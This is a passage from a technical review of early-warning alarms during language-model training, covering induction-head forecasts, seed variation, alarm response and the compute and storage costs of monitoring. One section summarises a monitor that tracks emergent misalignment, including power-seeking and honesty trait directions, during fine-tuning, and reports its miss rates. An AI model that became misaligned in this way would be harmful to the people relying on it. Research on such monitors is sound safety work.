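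The fixed forecast of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate lengthened the gap between alarm and event by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size by a factor of 2.35. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly steady fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898. Howe therefore replaced the fixed forecast with a proportional one, in which the event comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm.

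This version passed its own blind test, but it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule predicts an event between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the proportional rule predicts one between steps 6,105 and 7,480. The fraction is still unexplained and may differ for other capabilities or larger models.

If it did carry over, the amount of warning would depend on how late a capability appears. In a run like that of Olmo 3 32B, induction at 5 billion tokens would come after about 600 steps, and the alarm would give about nine minutes' notice. For a capability that appeared at 1 trillion tokens, the alarm would give about 30 hours' notice.

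Howe's experiments on grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples long before it generalizes to new ones, also show that an indicator can fail when training settings change. In runs like those used for calibration, a forecaster with several inputs gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms on models that had learned the wrong structure. When Howe changed how training controlled the size of the weights, the forecaster stopped giving useful warning because it had relied on weight norms to avoid false alarms. Another indicator, based on the spectrum of activations, had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation but failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions.

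### What public checkpoints can test

Howe also measured the two signals on public checkpoints of five Pythia models with 70M to 410M parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, while the copy advantage was 0.02 nats. By 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. In four of the five models, the previous-token rule triggered at an earlier checkpoint than the best loss threshold.

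The same order appeared in two generations of OLMo. In the first, the previous-token score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, when the copy advantage was only 0.71 nats, and the advantage had passed 2 nats by 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, with no copy advantage, and the next checkpoint Howe lists, at 21 billion, had passed the criterion. The lead in OLMo 2 could therefore be anything up to 20 billion tokens. Ai2's early-training rerun of OLMo 2 1B could narrow this down.

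These dates need not match those of other studies. Xu found that the first three induction heads of OLMo 1B appeared between neighbouring checkpoints at 10 and 23 billion tokens. Xu used the 0724 release, which may not be the one Howe measured. Howe also dated a benefit to the model's predictions, which one strong head or several weak ones could produce, while Xu counted heads whose attention passed a selectivity threshold. The two intervals overlap between 10 and 12 billion tokens, so the results could agree even if both studies used the same model.

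Van der Wal and colleagues released ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, including all three sizes that Howe used. Howe concludes that public checkpoints can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, because each suite has only one run per configuration. That is true of the models in Howe's sweep but not of all public suites.

For induction, though, the repeated runs don't help much, because the checkpoints are too far apart. If induction appeared at step 900 in one seed and the alarm came 16 per cent earlier, at about step 760, both would fall between the saved checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. For a capability that appears at step 50,000, the same proportional lead would span about eight checkpoints. Researchers can therefore use PolyPythias to test alarms for later events, and some of its runs include naturally occurring failures.

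### Variation between seeds

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these ten seeds per size to study how much chance affects when a capability appears. In their main task, a model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and must supply that number. They considered the capability to have appeared at the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was the correct token.

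The date varied widely between seeds of the same size. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten seeds learned it at both 160M and 410M parameters, but some smaller models never did. Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation in three other tasks, including working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. The date from one run is therefore a poor predictor of the date in another, even if only the seed changes. The seeds that failed could serve as runs without the event, although some might have learned the task with more training.

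The correct token's probability usually stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 influential heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that attention patterns are worth monitoring, but the method doesn't provide a warning because choosing the heads required the later checkpoint.

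Their results also show that the timing of an event depends on how it is defined, since different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different times within a single run. When they compared heads across several examples in the 410M models, they kept only the seven of ten seeds that had solved every example. A developer who tests one example might report a capability that the model has only in part, so it is safer to define the event by an average over a fixed set of examples.

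A model can lose a capability after acquiring it, so developers should keep measuring after the capability appears. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when each skill appeared. This method assumes that a model keeps a skill once it has it, which they report was true for their tasks. But Howe found that the best induction score in Pythia-70M fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

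Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs of a different event, the instability of two 410M runs. They calculated statistics of the weights at every checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. The two unstable runs entered one state too early and skipped the next, long before their accuracy dropped. These deviations are obvious in hindsight but may be of little use as an alarm. To predict final accuracy from only the first part of a run, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Their method also compared each run with the other seeds at the same step, which a developer with a single run can't do.

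### Lead times for other indicators

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) partly tested an alarm for unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. They studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data, such as bad medical advice. Every 10 steps, they projected the model's average activation onto seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking. A regression model then estimated the share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6 per cent.

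They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four chat models of 7B to 9B parameters and three seeds each. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four, so its median lead was zero.

All five flags on safe checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous. Howe counts by run, which makes these flags early warnings and leaves the monitor with no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe. Nghiem and colleagues sensibly describe the monitor as a way to decide when to run the more resource-intensive behavioural tests, rather than as a forecast.

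Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, reports longer leads on weaker evidence. Yang's indicator fits a set of clusters to a network's activations and compares their tightness $\beta$ with a critical value,

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))$ is the largest variance of the activations $z$ along any direction. Above $\beta_c$, clusters that start at the same point begin to separate. In an image model trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), Yang removed a step that prevents the representation from collapsing. The ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ departed from that of a normal run at epoch 2, and accuracy followed at epoch 10.

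This lead of eight epochs comes from one run per condition, and Yang chose both thresholds after seeing the results. A single normal run cannot show how often two normal runs would differ by as much. In another condition with smaller batches, the ratio also departed from normal at epoch 2, but the model ended up more accurate (about 70 per cent compared with 55). Yang acknowledges that detection times need to be tested on several seeds.

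Yang's grokking experiments, with three seeds per setting, suggest that crossing $\beta_c$ would make a poor alarm. The ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs. The three models trained without weight decay still hadn't generalized after 50,000 steps, while the other 12 generalized after about 1,250 to 38,000, depending on the setting. An alarm at the crossing would have sounded in all three unsuccessful runs, and long before generalization in the successful ones. Yang's own forecast also uses the strength of weight decay, which contributes most to predicting when a model will generalize.

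### When an alarm sounds

The model keeps changing while people investigate an alarm, so the training system should automatically save the current parameters and optimizer state when the alarm triggers, then save more often for a fixed period. The threshold for saving can be low because a false alarm uses only some extra storage. The team should agree in advance on a higher threshold or a second signal for waking an engineer or pausing the run.

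Next, developers should repeat the measurement on the saved checkpoint with different test items, text batches or sampling noise. If the change disappears, it was probably measurement error. If it remains, they can run the same test on the last checkpoint before the alarm to check that the measuring code has not changed since then.

They should then compare the time of the alarm with the run's log. A learning-rate change, a new data mix, a restart after a hardware failure or a spike in the loss could each explain the alarm. If the cause is still unclear, a short branch without the suspected change can show whether that change caused the alarm, as with slice losses.

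Closer tests should match the indicator that raised the alarm. For a new attention circuit, developers can remove the heads involved and measure the loss on repeated sequences. For a shift along a trait direction, they can sample answers and have people or another model grade them. If these tests find nothing, developers should keep watching through the usual lead time, since an alarm may come before any visible change in behaviour.

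Finally, they should record every alarm and its outcome, including events that no alarm preceded, and recalibrate when the setup changes. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints with LoRA, but about 22 per cent when they moved it to full fine-tuning. On a 14B Qwen model it missed all of them, and refitting it on that model's own runs lowered the miss rate to 16 per cent. Recalibration didn't make it reliable for models that were already misaligned at the start.

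## Cost, schedule and placement in a large run

An alarm rule is useful only if developers can afford to take readings often enough. For most of the indicators described so far, the calculations use a tiny fraction of a large run's compute. Idle accelerator time, storage and calibration runs usually cost more.

### Counting operations

In a dense model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about 4 more, 2 for the gradients of the activations and 2 for the gradients of the weights. A model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens therefore needs about $6ND$ operations. For a 7B model trained on 6 trillion tokens, this is

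$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (6\times10^{12}) \approx 2.5\times10^{23}.$$

The number of parameters cancels when developers compare a measurement with the run it belongs to. If all the readings together process $n_f$ tokens with forward passes only and $n_g$ tokens with gradients, their share of training compute is

$$\text{share} = \frac{n_f/3 + n_g}{D}.$$

A thousand evaluations on 10 million held-out tokens each process 10 billion tokens and use as much compute as training on 3.3 billion, or 0.06 per cent of the run. The formula also works for mixture-of-experts models, because evaluation and training compute are both calculated using only the parameters active for each token.

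The approximation leaves out the comparison of queries with keys and the weighted sum of values, which take more compute as the context gets longer. Based on the dimensions Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3 7B, these operations add about 12 per cent to the compute for a forward pass at the training context of 8,192 tokens, but only 2 per cent at 1,024. Relative to training, measurements on short texts therefore take slightly less compute than the formula gives.

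Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B on 512 H100 GPUs, each of which processed 7,700 tokens per second. At that speed, the example run of 6 trillion tokens takes 17.6 days without interruptions, or about 216,000 GPU-hours. It costs about $433,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for the 32B model. A step of 4.2 million tokens takes just over a second, and 1 per cent of the run takes about four hours.

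### The cost of each indicator

The table gives the formula's results for a thousand readings of each indicator. The test set sizes are examples, mostly similar to those in the studies described earlier.

| Measurement | Work per reading | Share of training compute for 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out slices | 10 million tokens, forward | 0.06% |
| Minimal pairs | 10,000 pairs, 50 tokens per sentence, forward | 0.006% |
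| Linear probes | 2,000 texts of 50 tokens, forward | 0.0006% |
| Attention-head scores | 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, forward | 0.003% |
| Short written answers | 1,000 prompts, 300 tokens each with the answer | 0.002% |
| Critical sharpness | 6 forward passes on a full training batch | 0.14% |
| Removing each head and MLP in turn | 1,056 components, 100,000 tokens each, forward | 0.6% |
| LLC of the whole model | 4 chains, 300 steps, 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with gradients | 0.7% |
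| Separate LLCs for 144 components | The same, 144 times | 94% |

A full-batch reading of critical sharpness takes six forward passes, or 12 operations per parameter per token. A training step takes 6, so the reading uses as much compute as two steps. An LLC estimate processes 4 × 300 × 32 × 1,024 = 39 million tokens with gradients, which takes about as much compute as nine steps. Fitting the probes adds almost no compute, since a hundred passes of logistic regression over 2,000 saved vectors at each of 32 layers take less than a ten-thousandth of the operations needed to produce the vectors.

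The last row is an upper bound for 144 components. When the sampler varies only one component, the backward pass can stop at that component's layer and skip the weight gradients for everything else. Averaged over layers, this roughly halves the compute. If the chains also reuse the same text, developers can save the activations that enter the layer and skip the earlier part of the forward pass, which reduces the compute to about a third of the original. But 144 is the number of heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B. Olmo 3 7B has 32 heads and one MLP in each of its 32 layers, or 1,056 components. Estimating every component's LLC a thousand times without these savings would take about seven times as much compute as the run. Developers who want component-level LLCs in a model of this size have to choose a few components and measure them at a few checkpoints.

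### Waiting for generated answers

Operation counts understate the accelerator time needed to generate written answers. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it has to write an answer one token at a time, with another pass through the weights for each. Much of the accelerator's capacity then goes unused unless the model writes many answers at once.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay on Olmo 3 7B, where one evaluation on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code took 0.78 hours. A thousand such evaluations in sequence would take 780 hours, nearly twice as long as the example run.

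A small transformer trained to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly cut the evaluation to 0.05 hours. It receives the model's activations at every layer as the model reads the question, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The speedup was larger after post-training, when answers are longer, at 61 times for the instruction-tuned model and 232 times for the reasoning model.

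The predictor first needs labels, which come from the model's full answers to about 29,500 training questions. The test sets contain about 17,500 questions, so this preparation probably takes longer than one ordinary evaluation. A predictor trained at step 200,000 still worked at the end of pretraining, with an AUROC of 0.75, so developers can take many readings without repeating this preparation.

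That figure concerns only the ranking of questions. An alarm depends on the average score, for which the results are less encouraging. When Liu and colleagues damaged the checkpoint at step 800,000 by adding noise to its weights, its true average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The predicted score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third as much. A fall in the predicted score is a good reason to run the full evaluation, but the true score can fall much further than the predicted one. Since the damage was artificial, the predictor might do better or worse on a real training failure.

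### Inside the training loop or on a copy

Developers can pause training and run a measurement on the same accelerators, or copy a checkpoint to other machines and let training continue.

Pausing training to take a measurement gives the result at once and lets the measurement use the optimizer's state. Critical sharpness benefits most from having that state because it needs the direction of the next update. When Kalra and colleagues measured it on published OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, they had no optimizer states, so they had to rebuild the optimizer's running averages over 100 steps without changing the weights. They then averaged the measurement over another 100 steps. If each of the 200 steps needed a gradient, and each measured step also needed six forward passes, one checkpoint took about as much compute as training on 26 million tokens, or six steps of the example run. That is three times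 the compute of a full-batch reading inside the loop, even though their batches were about 60 times smaller than those in the original run. The smaller batch also changes the stability threshold, so the values aren't directly comparable with those measured during the original run.

Pausing training to take a reading holds up every accelerator. A forward pass over 10 million tokens takes less than a second if it is spread perfectly over 512 GPUs, but loading the test data, switching the model to evaluation mode and collecting the results can take much longer. If each reading stops the run for a minute, a thousand readings take 16.7 hours, or 3.9 per cent of the run, although the forward passes account for only 0.06 per cent.

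Running measurements on separate machines avoids pausing training, but they cost money even while idle. In the example run, one extra machine with eight GPUs adds 1.6 per cent to the cost, as much as pausing training for 24 seconds at each of a thousand readings. It is therefore cheaper to run short, efficient measurements inside the training loop and move only the long ones to separate machines.

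At the same speed per GPU as in training, one such machine would evaluate 10 million tokens in just under a minute and complete an LLC estimate in about 11 minutes. The main run would advance about 600 steps in that time, which is as long as the whole induction window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Copying and queueing add to the delay.

Memory and software also affect the choice.

- **Sharded weights.** Large runs split each copy of the model across several accelerators. Ettinger and colleagues used 8 GPUs per copy for Olmo 3 7B and 64 for the 32B model. Ordinary forward passes already work with this arrangement. For weight statistics, developers can combine the maximum and the sum of squares from each part, but they can't get the median of a matrix from the medians of its parts.
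- **Sampling chains.** SGLD needs the original weights, the moving weights and a gradient. At 32 bits per number, these take 84 gigabytes for a 7B model, slightly more than one 80-gigabyte GPU holds. Spread over eight GPUs, they take 10.5 gigabytes on each, but a training job may not have that much to spare.
- **Attention code.** Fast attention kernels don't store the attention weights that head scores need. Developers can recalculate them for the last position of each test sequence only. Measurements based on the Hessian also need slower code, preferably on a copy.

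Reading even one number from a GPU can stall it, so the training software for Olmo 3 gathers metrics in batches and in the background. Developers can do the same with indicators by keeping the values on the GPUs and transferring them every few dozen steps.

### Storing checkpoints

The weights of a 7B model take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. To resume training, developers need 32-bit weights and the optimizer's two running averages, which together take about 84 gigabytes. A thousand checkpoints would take 14 terabytes for the 16-bit weights alone, or about 84 terabytes for the full training states.

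Writing checkpoints can slow a run more than any measurement does. In an early version of the training system described in *Reversible Foundations*, a background process uploaded each checkpoint to permanent storage, and throughput fell from the high 50,000s to about 4,000 tokens per second during an upload. After the developers moved the uploads away from the training process, throughput stayed at 56,000 to 57,000, apart from occasional slow steps.

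Small trials may not reveal such problems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days of data from a 504-GPU cluster used to train a 102-billion-parameter model. A storage bottleneck appeared with about 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. Across 406 bursts of checkpoint saving, the average write speed was 40 gigabytes per second, 16 per cent of the storage system's maximum of 250. At that rate, a full state of the example model would take about two seconds to write. Developers should test their saving schedule on the whole cluster before the run, with the uploads and measurements switched on.

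A rolling buffer limits the storage needed for full states. The system saves one every 100 steps and keeps only the last five, which take up 420 gigabytes. When an alarm sounds, the system stops deleting old states, so the team has states from before the alarm as well as after it. Without the buffer, the first state saved in response to an alarm might already contain the change.

It is worth saving the weights at every reading because researchers may later want to compute an indicator that nobody had thought of during the run. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 3-million-parameter language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped with the LLC. They measured how perturbing each attention head affected the loss on different tokens, and found a group of tokens, mostly spaces and line breaks, that the model had learned to treat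 differently from the rest. Earlier studies of this model had missed this group, and the researchers could follow its development only because they had checkpoints from throughout training.

### When to measure

Known structural changes cluster at the start of training and after the data changes, so evenly spaced readings would miss many of them. In Pythia, preferences for correct grammatical forms began to rise within about 100 million tokens. Different studies date the formation of induction heads to between 1 and 23 billion tokens, and the moral-vocabulary probe in OLMo 2 1B had nearly levelled off by 8 billion. Attention sinks spread through OLMo 1B much later, between 117 and 264 billion tokens.

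A schedule should therefore start with short intervals that grow in proportion to the time elapsed, then switch to intervals of fixed length. If the intervals kept growing by 10 per cent, readings near the middle of the example run would be about 300 billion tokens apart, which is longer than the period in which the sinks spread.

Regular readings also detect structures that don't last. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a fixed set of regression tasks and used checkpoints at both linear and logarithmic intervals. Some models first approached a general method that worked on new tasks, then specialized in the tasks they had seen, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. Someone who compared only an early checkpoint with the final one could have missed the general method.

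The table gives a schedule for the example run, with two further stages modelled on those of Olmo 3 7B. The step count restarts from zero at each change of stage.

| Stage | When to take readings | Readings | Changes to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to step 10,000 (42 billion tokens) | Step 0, then from step 10 at steps 10% apart | 74 | Grammar, induction heads, early probe gains, end of warm-up |
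| Rest of pretraining | Every 2,000 steps (8.4 billion tokens), and at the end | 712 | Attention sinks, slow trends, structures that fade |
| Mid-training, 100 billion tokens | From step 10 at steps 10% apart, then every 2,000 after step 10,000 | 93 | Rapid gains on the new kinds of data |
| Long documents, 50 billion tokens | The same, with an extra reading before the first update | 76 | Changes in the use of distant context |

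This comes to about 950 readings, which leaves 50 of a thousand for closer measurement after alarms. About seven readings fall in the induction window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and 17 or 18 fall in the interval when sinks spread through OLMo 1B. In the later part of pretraining, readings are about 35 minutes apart.

The first 10,000 steps take only about three hours, so developers have to automate everything in that period. The earliest readings are just a second or two apart, too close together to copy a checkpoint for each one. Pausing training for these readings is acceptable because there are few of them. Seventy-four one-minute pauses take up 0.3 per cent of the run.

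Developers should schedule these readings by tokens or steps, because fractions of a run don't transfer between models. In the 3-million-parameter language model, the induction circuit was still forming a third of the way through training. In the example run, 23 billion tokens is only 0.4 per cent of the total.

Developers also need frequent readings when the training data changes. Kalra and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B and found that its accuracy on school mathematics jumped from 25 to 58 per cent at a single checkpoint, 5 billion tokens into mid-training. With the proposed schedule and Olmo 3's mid-training batch size, developers would have 58 readings over 5 billion tokens, enough to tell a gradual rise from a sudden one.

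The learning rate and batch size may change along with the data at such a boundary. When Olmo 3 7B moved from pretraining to mid-training, the learning rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.00003 to 0.00021, and the batch size halved. A bend in a curve there has at least three possible causes. Developers should therefore save the full training state just before the boundary, so that they can start short branches from that state.

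When developers change the model itself during training, they need two checkpoints at the same step, one before the change and one after. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which studies models that gain layers during training, generally used checkpoints every 2,000 steps for its 1.7B and 3B models. It added one just before each growth event and another immediately after, before any further update. Comparing the two shows the effect of adding layers, separately from what the model learned afterwards. The extra reading at the start of the long-document stage serves the same purpose if developers change how the model encodes positions.

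### Figures from open and frontier runs

The public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B are roughly 18 minutes apart at the reported training speed. Those of Apertus 8B are about fifty times as far apart in tokens. Either team may have saved checkpoints more often during the run.

The available times for evaluation include other work. Ettinger and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 32B took 36 hours, and that evaluation, merging and checkpoint confirmation then took about 12 hours, or about a quarter of the total. Evaluation used a larger share of compute in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Mid-training took about 1.5 days, including merging and evaluation. None of these figures isolates the overhead of measurements taken during training, which would be the most useful figure for a developer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the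 previous generation of models, lists fast storage, fast connections between machines and monitoring for hardware failures among the requirements for keeping GPUs busy. Measurements compete with training for storage and connections.

Much less is known about monitoring costs in frontier runs. To apply the formula, an outsider would need the number of training tokens, the number and size of the readings, and how long accelerators spent waiting. The figures from Anthropic's snapshot tests, discussed earlier, don't include this information. They also don't make clear how often the company saves checkpoints or how long it keeps them.

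Very large runs probably save checkpoints often because hardware fails so often. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours, and an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. A developer who saves often enough to recover from such failures can measure many of these checkpoints before deleting them, but would have to copy them elsewhere first.

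The compute needed to read transcripts from reinforcement learning is easier to estimate, since training already produces them. If a grader the same size as the trained model reads 300,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, it processes 3 billion tokens with forward passes, which takes about as much compute as training on 1 billion tokens. Very long transcripts or written explanations from the grader would increase the compute needed.

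### Three sets of measurements

Calibrating an alarm can take more compute than the measurements. If no alarm sounds in 59 runs, that is enough to bound the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. Those runs would take 0.2 per cent of the example run's compute if each trained a 160M model on 10 billion tokens, and 14 per cent if each trained a 1B model on 100 billion tokens. Most teams have only enough compute to test an alarm thoroughly on small models and then check it on a few larger ones.

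Staff time is harder to price, but it easily exceeds the cost of the smaller calculations. At $2 per GPU-hour, a thousand evaluations of the held-out slices cost about $240. Building the slices, checking the code and investigating a single false alarm will cost far more than that in staff time.

The budgets below use the schedule of about 950 readings. They assume that, in the small set, each reading inside the loop causes a ten-second delay, and that extra machines run throughout training.

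| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Held-out slices, minimal pairs, probes, head scores, short answers and weight norms at every reading | The small set, plus critical sharpness at every reading, full written benchmarks at every fifth, and removal of each component at 100 checkpoints | The medium set, plus the whole-model LLC at every reading, LLCs for 20 components at 100 checkpoints, and three branches of 10 billion tokens |
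| Placement | Inside the loop | Critical sharpness inside the loop, the rest on one extra eight-GPU machine | The same, with three extra machines |
| Calibration | Curves from earlier runs | Curves from earlier runs | 59 runs at 160M and ten at 1B |
| Storage | 13 TB of weights | 13 TB of weights and 8 TB of full states | 80 TB of full states |
| Share of the run's cost | 0.7% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Price at $2 per GPU-hour | $3,000 | $7,400 | $32,000 |

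The prices exclude storage and staff. In the small set, delay accounts for nearly all of the 0.7 per cent and the calculations for 0.07. In the medium set, the extra machine accounts for 1.6 of the 1.7 per cent and would often be idle, so a team that can borrow spare capacity would pay less. In the large set, the extra machines account for 4.7 per cent, calibration for 2.6 and critical sharpness for the rest. The additional LLC estimates and branches would use a little over half of the extra machines' capacity, leaving room to repeat failed chains.

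These shares are for a run of 6 trillion tokens. In a run of 300 billion tokens, like Pythia's, the same calculations would take a share of compute twenty times as large, or about 13 per cent for a thousand whole-model LLC estimates. For a run that short, developers would have to use smaller test sets or take fewer readings.
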